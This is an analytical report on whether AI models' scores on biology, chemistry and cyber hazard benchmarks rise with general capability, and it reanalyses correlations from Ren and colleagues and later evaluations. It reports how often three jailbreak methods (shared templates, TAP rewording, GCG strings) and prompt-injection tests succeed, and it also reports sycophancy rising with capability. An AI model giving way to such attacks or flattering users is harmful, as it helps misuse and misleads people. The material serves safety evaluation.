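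WMDP's lead over MMLU is not a firm result, though. Among base models the order reverses, with MMLU at 0.931 and WMDP at 0.906. WMDP may also fit the composite well partly because it is multiple-choice, like most of the tests in the composite. Among chat models, all eight multiple-choice benchmarks correlate with the composite at 0.83 or more, while the other four correlate at 0.81 or less, including competition maths at only 0.615.

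GPQA, the graduate-level science exam, is a useful comparison because it was not one of the twelve. Its capabilities correlation was 0.777 for chat models and 0.804 for base models, lower than WMDP biology's in both groups. GPQA was very hard for models of this generation, and a test ranks models less reliably when many of them are close to guessing, so its lower correlation doesn't show that WMDP is a better measure of scientific ability.

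So an evaluator who knew only a model's results on logic puzzles, school science and common sense could have predicted its WMDP rank about as well as its MMLU rank.

### Training compute

Training compute predicted the chat models' biology ranking slightly better than the capabilities score did (0.911 against 0.875), but Ren and colleagues had compute figures for only 21 of the 26 models, so the difference may not be meaningful. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the two measures predicted the rankings almost equally well.

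The compute result matters because compute is not an exam score. The link between capability and hazard did not weaken much when compute replaced the exams as the measure of capability. It should have weakened a good deal if it came only from overlapping questions or from skill at multiple choice unrelated to scale.

The correlation with compute isn't fully separate evidence, however, because the capabilities score and training compute put the base models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.965. A second version of the study, in the NeurIPS 2024 conference proceedings, gives the correlation between capability and compute as 0.94 in one place and 0.96 in another. These correlations are too high to tell from the data whether hazardous knowledge follows capability or compute. For the chat models, biology accuracy had a correlation of 0.875 with capability and 0.911 with compute.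 Using those figures, the partial correlation between biology accuracy and capability, with compute held fixed, is about 0.13 if capability and compute correlate at 0.94, and about zero if they correlate at 0.96. This estimate is unreliable because it depends so heavily on a small change in one input, and because the inputs come from different sets of models. The study supports a looser claim, that in this generation, models trained with more compute were more capable and knew more hazardous material.

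### How firm the figures are

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For chat models, the capability ranking accounts for about 77% of the variation in biology ranks, 74% in cyber ranks and 66% in chemistry ranks. Some of the remaining variation is noise, particularly in chemistry, which has the fewest questions. The rest presumably reflects differences in what each developer's training data contained.

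Sampling error is substantial with so few models. The usual approximation gives these 95% intervals for the chat models:

| Part of WMDP | Capabilities correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.70 to 0.94 |

Every interval lies above 0.4, which Ren and colleagues treat as the upper limit of a low correlation. The intervals also overlap almost completely, so the study can't show that scores in one field track capability more closely than scores in another.

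Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 26 models as independent. Eight of the models are different sizes of one family, Qwen-1.5, and they include four of the six least capable, so anything unusual about Qwen's training data had a lot of influence on the bottom of the ranking. If each family counted as a single observation, there would be nine observations, and the interval for biology would run from about 0.49 to 0.97. That assumption is deliberately too strict, since models from one family do differ in size and skill, so the true interval is somewhere between the two calculations. The link is strong and positive even under the strict assumption, but the exact figure of 0.875 deserves little weight.

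Overlap between the general benchmarks and the hazard questions could also have raised the measured correlation. MMLU includes virology and computer security, and MedQA is a medical exam, so a model trained on a lot of text about infectious disease would score higher on both the general benchmarks and the hazard questions. But the other ten benchmarks have no obvious connection with weapons, which limits the effect. Assuming again that all twelve count equally and correlate with one another at 0.675, the worst case is that MMLU and MedQA correlate perfectly with WMDP biology. Dropping both would then lower the biology correlation from 0.875 to about 0.81. The real effect must be smaller, because neither test correlates perfectly with WMDP.

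Ren and colleagues report a related check in the proceedings version. They removed one general benchmark at a time, rebuilt the capabilities scores and measured how far the scores shifted. Removing MMLU had a small effect on base models and a negligible one on chat models, and the reverse was true for MedQA. Removing the collection of hard reasoning problems, which are unrelated to biology, had the largest effect. The check is indirect because they never removed MMLU and MedQA together, and because they measured changes in the capabilities scores rather than in their correlation with WMDP.

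The proceedings version is more useful as a test of how much the analysts' choices matter. It uses 22 chat models and 24 base models instead of 26 and 27, and fourteen general benchmarks, with GPQA and a text-prediction test added. It calculates the benchmark weights from ranks instead of raw scores, so that a few extreme models have less influence. It leaves out the weakest and strongest chat models in the larger sample (Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Mixtral 8x22B), which narrows the range a little.

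The WMDP results changed little. For chat models they were 0.87 for biology, 0.86 for chemistry and 0.87 for cyber, and for base models 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86. Chemistry changed most among chat models, from 0.81 to 0.86, which removed the apparent gap between it and the other fields. All 22 chat models also appear in the larger sample, so this is not a replication, but it shows that the finding doesn't depend on one choice of benchmarks or on a few models at the extremes.

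### Direct requests for harmful help

WMDP measures what a model knows. Ren and colleagues also tested how models respond to harmful requests, and among chat models those results were much less closely linked to capability.

One of these tests was *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a set of several hundred requests that most people would want a public model to refuse. It uses a classifier to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request. One category covers illegal drugs as well as chemical and biological weapons, so it is broader than the matching parts of WMDP.

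Ren and colleagues scored each model's safety by the share of attempts that failed. For direct biochemical requests, that score's correlation with capability was −0.58 among base models and −0.09, practically zero, among chat models. Reversing the signs to match the WMDP figures gives correlations of 0.58 and 0.09 between capability and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

They repeated the test with three kinds of jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. The first kind wraps the request in a template that people have written and shared online. In the second, known as TAP, another AI model keeps rewording the request. The third, GCG, adds a string of text that a computer search has optimised. The correlations between capability and successful biochemical requests were:

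| How the request reaches the model | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Human-written jailbreak template | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Rewording by another model (TAP) | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Among base models, attack success rises with capability, much as success would on any other writing task. These models have not been trained to refuse, so they fail mainly because they lack competence. A weak model goes off topic or produces nonsense, which the classifier marks as a failed attack, while a stronger one writes something that answers the request.

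Whether a chat model answers a question depends on its refusal training as well as its capability. The amount of refusal training and how well it works vary between companies, and needn't follow capability. In a comparison of 33 models and defences, Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that resistance to attack was independent of model size.

Together, the two sets of results suggest that chat training changed the models' behavior but removed little of their knowledge. Most of the chat models share their pretraining with a base model in the sample. From base to chat models, the WMDP biology correlation fell only from 0.925 to 0.875, while the correlation for direct biochemical requests fell from 0.58 to 0.09. If chat training had removed hazardous knowledge from the more capable models, the WMDP correlation should have fallen sharply too.

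The evidence for this reading is limited. With samples this small, the intervals for the two correlations overlap, running from about 0.25 to 0.79 for the base models' 0.58 and from about −0.32 to 0.47 for the chat models' 0.09. The stronger support is that the correlation is consistently lower among chat models, for all four ways of delivering the biochemical requests. The same is true when HarmBench's categories are combined, where direct requests give 0.66 for base models and 0.18 for chat models.

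A correlation near zero shows only that the more capable chat models were not clearly more or less compliant than the others. It doesn't show that chat models refuse, since it could have been close to zero whether they all complied with almost every request or all refused almost every one. In the proceedings version, Ren and colleagues describe this as models no longer becoming less safe with scale. That is fair for direct requests but too generous for jailbreaks, because successful TAP attacks on chat models still rose with capability (a correlation of 0.43 with all categories combined). Someone who gets past the refusals can access the knowledge that WMDP measures, and the more capable models have more of it.

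### Mixed results in cybersecurity

The cyber comparison is more complicated because the other test that Ren and colleagues used, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2*, consists of several tests. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) designed it to measure what models do when given security work, in contrast to multiple-choice tests such as WMDP's cyber part, which they regard as mainly testing recall. The table gives the correlation of each part with capability. A positive figure means that the outcome in the third column becomes more common as capability rises.

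| Part | What the model receives | Outcome | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Programs of about 100 lines with a planted flaw | The model exploits the flaw | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Instruct | Ordinary requests to write code | The code contains a known security weakness | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| MITRE | Requests for help with a cyberattack | The model helps | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Prompt injection | User text that tries to override the operator's instructions | The model obeys it | 0.17 | 0.19 |
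| False refusal | Harmless security questions that look suspicious | The model refuses | 0.44 | 0.25 |

MITRE takes its requests from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and is named after the organisation that produces it. It is the part most like HarmBench, since another AI model judges whether the tested model went along with a malicious request. More capable base models helped slightly more often than less capable ones, while more capable chat models helped less often. The proceedings version shows a stronger reversal, with a correlation of 0.25 for base models and −0.55 for chat models.

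On the Instruct part, by contrast, more capable chat models wrote insecure code more often. The correlation was 0.86, the same as for WMDP's cyber questions. A typical request is for a program that reads a spreadsheet file, and the test checks whether the code contains any of 50 kinds of weakness. Refusal training doesn't apply because the requests are harmless. Weak models may have looked safer only because they wrote less working code, and so had fewer chances to include a recognisable flaw.

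Together, the Instruct and MITRE results fit the explanation from HarmBench. Chat training appears to remove the link with capability, or even reverse it, when a request is openly malicious, but the link stays strong when the request looks ordinary. The evidence that more capable chat models help attackers less is thin, since the interval for the −0.40 on MITRE runs from about −0.69 to zero. In HarmBench's cybercrime category, which uses different requests and judges, the more capable chat models instead complied slightly more often when asked directly (0.20).

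The Exploit part has a much lower correlation with capability than WMDP, even though it measures skill and so should resemble WMDP. One reason may be that the tasks were too hard. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with better general coding ability did better at exploitation, but most models failed to solve the test cases completely, and a test that most models fail separates them poorly. The gap could also mean that knowing about attacks and carrying them out depend on somewhat different abilities.

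The sign of the Exploit figure is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues describe the score as a "vulnerability detection rate" and report a negative correlation with capability. Read literally, that would mean that more capable models were worse at exploiting flaws, the opposite of what Bhatt and colleagues found. The team probably inverted the score, as they did for WMDP, and left this out of the description. The study seems to contain other sign errors. On MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking in text-based games, the correlation for chat models is −0.46 in one version of the paper and +0.46 in the other, although both versions say that a positive figure means safer behaviour. The WMDP results have the same sign in both versions, and that sign matches the team's explicit description of how they scored the test.

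Sycophancy is an exception to the pattern in which knowledge scores follow capability and behaviour scores don't. It is a behaviour, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, but it rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.67 among chat models and 0.66 among base models. Chat training weakened the link with capability for harmful requests but not for sycophancy. In discussing machine ethics, Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour, but warn readers not to rely on it without measuring each test.

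### Whether the result carries over to other models

When some of the team summarised the work online, a reader with the username shash42 raised an objection that applies directly to WMDP. The reader argued that a correlation across existing models reflects how AI happened to develop and reveals little about the benchmark itself. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from new models, the WMDP correlation would change direction. The reader added that an analyst could lower a correlation by deliberately picking more models with safety measures applied.

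The co-author who replied, adamk, largely agreed. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) already had a footnote saying that the correlations may change as models improve. Its example was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores had followed scale less closely among weaker models than they did by 2024. In the reply, adamk added that the correlations depend on the models and on the general benchmarks used for the capabilities score, so nobody should read them as proof of an intrinsic or causal connection. The team did not claim that the figures would hold for more capable models or for models trained with new safety techniques.

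The concession in the reply is real, but the finding still stands. In the 2024 sample, the hazardous knowledge of nine model families grew along with their other capabilities under the training methods of the time, which mostly meant more data, more parameters and some chat training. That is good evidence of how models developed by default in those years. It doesn't show what happens when a developer filters the training data or removes knowledge after training, because the comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of either.

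Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked what the team meant by the slope of a benchmark, and pointed out that the only information slope adds to a correlation is how widely the scores are spread. In reply, adamk acknowledged that the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every test. The headline WMDP figures therefore don't show how much more hazardous knowledge the best models had than weaker ones.

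According to adamk, the method makes most sense when all the models have had the same kind of training, or even belong to the same family. Separating base models from chat models partly meets this condition. Qwen-1.5, with eight sizes from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters, would have allowed a comparison within one family, but the published WMDP correlations pool all nine families.

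## Biology and chemistry scores on newer models

Scores on biology and chemistry hazard tests have kept rising with general ability across model generations, much as they did in the 2024 sample. The link is harder to find among the strongest models of 2026. Their scores on WMDP's biology questions are now nearly the same, and harder laboratory tests can rank them quite differently from a general science exam.

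### WMDP biology is near its ceiling

GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions in early 2024. Two open models from 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score about 86%. The latter two scores come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, in which Meta compared Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter programming model, with three larger open models.

Meta also gave the four models the text questions from VCT and two other SecureBio tests, and marked the answers just as strictly. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. The table gives percentages with 95% margins of error.

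| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | MBCT | HPCT | VCT (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 27.3 ± 7.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 40.7 ± 8.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 38.5 ± 6.8 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 25.7 ± 8.0 |
| CWM | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 23.8 ± 6.2 |
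| Human experts | – | – | 33.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

The four models rank in the same order on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. This is limited evidence that the two sets of scores are related, because two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. Some of the places also depend on gaps within the margins of error. Llama 4 Maverick leads gpt-oss-120b by 0.1 points in biology and 3.2 in chemistry, and Qwen3-Coder leads CWM by 1.3 in chemistry. The chemistry scores only separate the models into two groups, with Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b above Qwen3-Coder and CWM.

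Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on VCT, a larger gap than sampling error would easily produce. This is possibly because Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, and Llama 4 Maverick has no such setting. Longer reasoning should help more with a failed experiment than with recalling a fact. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a study of many models on laboratory tests, likewise found that reasoning models generally did better than their standard counterparts. In that study, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored highest on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure. It scored 45.1%, compared with 38.4% for human experts.

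According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, every biorisk benchmark with publicly described questions and methods has saturated rapidly, including those built to capture practical laboratory skill. SecureBio's Bryce Cai likewise called many of the tests "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. "Saturated" can mean that models have little room left to improve, as on WMDP biology, or that they have passed the experts by a wide margin, as on VCT, where the best scores are still only a little over half.

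### Rising scores from one generation to the next

Comparisons that span several years provide the clearest evidence that the 2024 pattern continued. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models over three years on eight tests, including the text part of VCT and the biology questions from GPQA, MMLU and WMDP. The top score on the VCT questions more than quadrupled, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virologists.

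In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full VCT, including images. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Open models have also improved. Meta's four scored between 31% and 48% on HPCT, while the 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some newer and some older, scored between 48% and 61%. The two companies may not have used the same version of the test.

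The same pattern appears within one developer's range. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on all four of the company's hazard benchmarks, including WMDP biology and chemistry. Cai adds that trends in biology seem to match those in other fields, so a general sense of where AI is heading probably applies to biology too. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is informed by Cai's experience running these tests professionally.

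### Eight open models compared with a general exam

Ren and colleagues' calculation requires hazard and general scores for the same models. Reflection, the company behind Beam, tested 13 open models on VCT in 2026 and published general benchmark results for eight of them. GLM-5.2 scored highest on the text questions, at 56.4%, followed by Inkling at 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%, and Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 50.5%. Virologists scored 21.1%.

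GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, is the obvious comparison for general ability. The eight models rank in the same order on it as on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. The general ranking is therefore fairly reliable, even though the GPQA scores span only 6.5 points.

GLM-5.2, Inkling and Beam have the three highest VCT scores among the eight models. Those three places limit how high or low the correlation between VCT and GPQA can be. It is highest if the other five models rank in the same order on VCT as on GPQA, and lowest if they rank in the reverse order.

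| Model | GPQA Diamond | GPQA rank | VCT rank, highest case | VCT rank, lowest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92.6% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.7% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.9% | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Beam | 90.6% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Inkling | 87.2% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 87.0% | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 74 in the highest case and 142 in the lowest, so

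highest ρ = 1 − (6 × 74) / (8 × 63) = 0.12,

lowest ρ = 1 − (6 × 142) / (8 × 63) = −0.69.

Even the highest possible figure is close to zero. The same method sets limits for three other tests that Reflection ran on these models:

| Test | Lowest possible correlation with GPQA | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT, routine molecular biology | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| HPCT, work with human pathogens | 0.12 | 0.37 |
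| VCT, text questions | −0.69 | 0.12 |

Scores on routine molecular biology may still track GPQA scores closely, since the two GPQA leaders, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, also come first and second there. Scores on the two tests closest to practical work with viruses do not. Beam ranks sixth of the eight models on GPQA but first on HPCT.

These low figures don't overturn the 2024 result. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from very small models to large ones, while these eight are all strong models of similar age, so noise affects their order far more. The top five on HPCT are within one percentage point of each other, but the test has 100 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points. A correlation of 0.12 across eight models has a 95% interval from roughly −0.64 to 0.76, so the underlying link could still be fairly strong. Even so, GPQA would have been a poor guide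 to which of these models gives the best help with a failed virology experiment.

Refusals probably don't explain the mismatch. Reflection marked refused VCT and HPCT questions as wrong and didn't count them separately. It did count refusals on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about rare expert knowledge. Beam refused 4.9% of those, the second-highest rate of the 13 models.

A lead on a knowledge test also may not carry over to tasks with tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tasks in which a model works as an agent, writing code and running biology software. Reflection used two of them. In one, the agent must design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In the other, it must get a sequence past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Beam, which ranked first on HPCT, ranked eleventh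 of 13 on both. Each task has only ten target sequences, though. Beam also solved all ten fragment problems at least once in three attempts, so part of its problem was inconsistency.

### When refusals lower the score

Refusals affect scores much more for the leading closed models. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT questions and more than half of MBCT questions, and that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions. To correct for this, SecureBio also scores each model only on the questions it answered.

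How refusals are scored can change which of two models ranks higher. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. If refusals count as wrong, its score falls to 0.84 × 57.2, or about 48%. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%. GPT-5.4 therefore ranks higher only if refusals are excluded.

The uncorrected score understates a model's knowledge, and the corrected score covers only the questions the model answered, which may be easier or harder than the ones it refused. Claude Opus 4's corrected HPCT result was higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7%, but it is based on less than a tenth of the test.

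If the companies with the most capable models also train them to refuse the most, scores that aren't corrected for refusals will make the correlation with general capability look weaker among those models, even if their hazardous knowledge hasn't fallen. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off, and the model refused nothing on VCT or MBCT. Outside researchers who test the public version of a model usually can't get such filters switched off.

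### The Bio Capabilities Index

A single biology test covers a narrow skill, and many models have taken only some of the tests. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks range from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code that operates laboratory machines, so the index measures practical skill with tools as well as knowledge. SecureBio publishes the index on a public dashboard with results from more than a dozen measures, covering models that nine companies released over more than three years.

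SecureBio builds the index with item response theory, the same method the ECI uses, to place models that took different tests on the same scale. SecureBio also runs every test through one standard procedure, which removes some of the noise from combining results published by different companies.

Scores on the index have risen clearly across successive generations of models, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. But some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards and the index counts refusals as failures.

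That makes the score hard to interpret for models that often refuse. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at the DNA-screening task. On the fragment task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half the time and made no errors in the attempts it completed. Standard item response theory has no separate term for willingness, so it would treat both cases as low ability. For such models, the index is closer to a measure of how much help an ordinary user can get, and it gives only a lower limit on what the model could do.

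SecureBio also published a chart of biological capability against cyber capability to argue that biology will follow the path cybersecurity took in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that governments had to improvise a response. SecureBio gives no correlation for the chart, and the two scores would rise together anyway because the models span a range of release dates. The chart is reasonable evidence that hazardous abilities in both fields grow as AI improves, but much weaker evidence that a jump in cyber skill gives advance warning of one in biology. Because the index and the ECI share a method, comparing them would test the link with general ability more directly. It would also show which models are unusually strong or weak in biology for their overall level.

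### Progress on the hardest tasks

A benchmark's average score can hide which tasks models are improving on. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, examined individual tasks. They used item response theory to find which tasks still distinguish between models, and a scheme for interpreting what each task might mean for real-world risk. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a smaller set of harder ones still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk.

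Suppose a test has 100 questions, and every recent model answers the same 80 correctly. If one model gets 5 of the remaining 20 and its successor gets 15, the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, but the score on the hard questions triples. If the hard questions are the ones that bear on risk, the overall score greatly understates the change.

Ellison and colleagues' finding also complicates the claim that biology tests are saturated. Some questions can still be informative when a test is saturated as a whole, so evaluators can learn more from an old benchmark by reporting its hard questions separately. However, a score based on 20 questions is much noisier than one based on 100. The link to real-world risk also still rests on a theory about which tasks matter, and benchmark results alone can't confirm that theory.

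### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. SecureBio's main tests all concern biology, and none has a chemistry counterpart. Companies have also prioritized biology. Meta's assessment focused on biological agents, and its only dedicated chemistry benchmark was WMDP's. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives the usual reasons for doing so, such as the cost, ease of concealment and destructive potential of biological weapons.

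Reflection's scores for 13 open models are the largest recent set of WMDP chemistry results. They range from 58.6% to 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 first, GLM-5.2 second at 77.5% and Kimi K3 third at 77%. The spread of nearly 20 points suggests that the chemistry questions still separate models. But Reflection used Li and colleagues' letter-probability method, which doesn't let a model reason before answering, while Meta let its models write out an answer. Beam scored 90.6% on GPQA, but its 62.4% on WMDP chemistry under Reflection's method was slightly below the 64.6% that the much smaller CWM scored under Meta's. The difference in method may explain much of that result, so the two companies' chemistry scores shouldn't be ranked together.

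*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a chemistry test, with questions from subject experts, in which the model must recognise a chemical from a picture of its structure, assess its hazards and judge what response is appropriate. This test is closer to practical chemistry than WMDP is. But on its other hazard benchmarks, Amazon compared the model only with two of its own earlier systems, so the report adds little to a comparison across companies.

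*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent chemistry evidence across several developers. It tested 12 commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on 1,938 biology and 1,835 chemistry questions. Chemistry scores rose from 44.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, to 79.5% for GPT-5.5. The improvement in biology was smaller, from 66.6% to 88.2% for the same two models.

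Most of these questions are ordinary science from existing exams, including Chinese college entrance papers. Jin and colleagues classed only 304 of the 3,773 as specific to a hazard, and 265 of those are about chemistry. This split allows a rough version of the 2024 comparison, using the whole set as a general science exam and the 304 questions as a hazard test. The two rankings of models have a correlation of 0.93, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.98. The figure is somewhat inflated because the whole set includes the hazard questions and all the questions are multiple-choice, but the hazard questions make up only 8% of the set, so the overlap can't account for much of the agreement.

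The order of the top models also changes here. GPT-5.5 leads on the whole set, but DeepSeek V4 Pro leads on the hazard questions by 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.6. Kimi K3 drops from second on the whole set to fourth on the hazard questions.

Biology and chemistry agree less well with each other in this sample. The squared differences between the models' two ranks add up to 86, which gives a correlation of

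ρ = 1 − (6 × 86) / (12 × 143) = 0.70.

The squared differences between the models' biology and chemistry ranks add up to 86, and three models, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.8, account for 77 of that. Opus 4.8 is second in chemistry and eighth in biology, while Opus 4.5 is ninth in chemistry and fourth in biology. Across the other nine models, the rank correlation is 0.97.

There is a specific reason to distrust the three Opus models' scores, although leaving out inconvenient models after seeing the results would normally be bad practice. In a separate part of the study, which tested conversations about hazardous topics, these models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of turns. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a filter on Anthropic's servers. Their knowledge test marks an empty reply as wrong, so the same filter could have lowered either subject's score by an unknown amount. Opus 4.8 scored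 6.3 points lower than Opus 4.5 in biology and 7.4 points higher in chemistry, which would be odd if the scores reflected knowledge alone.

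## Cyber scores on newer models

AI models' hacking skills have mostly grown along with their general capability, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was well above that trend. Multiple-choice questions would have been little help in predicting such a jump, because scores on them can barely change even when general ability rises a lot.

### A small gain on knowledge questions

A more capable model can score only slightly higher on cyber. Of the two open models that Li and colleagues tested on WMDP, Yi-34B beat Zephyr-7B by 14.4 points on the general exam MMLU and by 10.8 points on WMDP biology, but by only 2.9 points on WMDP cyber (45.8% against 42.9%). That is 0.75 points in biology and 0.20 points in cyber for each extra point on MMLU.

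This is compatible with the 0.86 correlation between cyber accuracy and capability among the 2024 chat models, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Two models are too few to establish a slope, and the 2.9-point gap is only about twice its standard error, which is roughly 1.5 points on the 2,225 questions in the first version of the test.

Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap between cyber and biology. Corrected for guessing, Zephyr-7B scored about 24% in cyber and 54% in biology, while Yi-34B scored about 28% and 68%. Many of the cyber questions require working through code or raw network data, which is harder than recalling a fact. Scores rise slowly near the guessing level, so cyber scores could rise faster as models improve.

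### From questions to tasks

Evaluators have since moved from asking models about hacking to having them do it in a closed test environment. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from the testing company Irregular, explains the distinction by defining a cyber capability as the ability to apply knowledge to reach a goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, began in 2023 with chat questions. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must get into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and then built simulated networks for multi-step attacks.

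Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how the main tests award marks:

| Kind of test | Example | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Cybench, 40 challenges from four competitions | Share of challenges solved |
| Reproducing a known flaw | CyberGym, 1,507 flaws | Share of flaws the model uses to crash the program |
| Exploit writing, with partial credit | ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser component | Average share of 16 levels of access reached |
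| Exploit writing, all or nothing | ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Share of flaws the model turns into full control |
| Simulated network | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack | Average number of steps completed |

Blind guessing earns nothing on these tests, so weak models score near 0%. The practical maximum can be well below 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws in the benchmark allow full control, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

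Cyber task scores have risen much faster than the WMDP example suggests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. Older tests soon became too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company had judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin had combined its AI agents with extra training and human expertise, so an unmodified model may still have had room to improve.

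Task tests also measure more than cyber skill. A model attacking a simulated network has to plan, track its progress and recover from mistakes, skills that also help with ordinary office work. Irregular notes that weak planning often limits models' cyber performance, and that coding skill and cyber capability are probably highly correlated. Part of the link between task scores and general capability therefore comes from the design of the tests, because a model that gets better at long projects of any kind will score higher even if it has learned nothing new about security.

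### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI combines these tests into a Cyber ECI, a counterpart to its general capability index. The general index contains almost no security tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks and fits the difficulty and slope of all the benchmarks, general and cyber, together. It then holds those estimates fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the general index.

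Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis lists 15 sources of scores. The total is 34 only if each difficulty level and each simulated network is counted separately, so the evidence is narrower than it sounds. Of those 34, 15 are OpenAI's internal networks, with scores from OpenAI's own reports. According to Epoch AI, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two cyber benchmarks to get a Cyber ECI, so some models' positions are based on very few tests.

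A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on security tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Comparing the two scores can therefore show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its overall level. The rescaling removes any long-run difference in how fast hacking skill and general capability grow, so the index can't be used to measure that difference.

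Suppose that, before rescaling, GPT-5 was 60 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in cyber and 20 units above it in general capability, so cyber skill had grown three times as fast. The rescaling sets both gaps to 20 points, in this case by dividing the cyber units by three, which hides the faster growth. A sudden jump would still be visible. If the next model gained 30 cyber units when the trend implied 15, it would appear five points above the line.

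The joint fit has a similar effect even before the rescaling. It gives each model a single capability figure for all the benchmarks, so an unusually fast rise in cyber scores can show up as steep slopes for the cyber tests rather than as more cyber skill in the models.

Epoch AI shows the cyber and general capability indices side by side, but its documentation doesn't report a correlation between them. A high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the cyber scale is designed to rise at the same pace as the general one and newer models score higher on both.

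### Growth measured in hours

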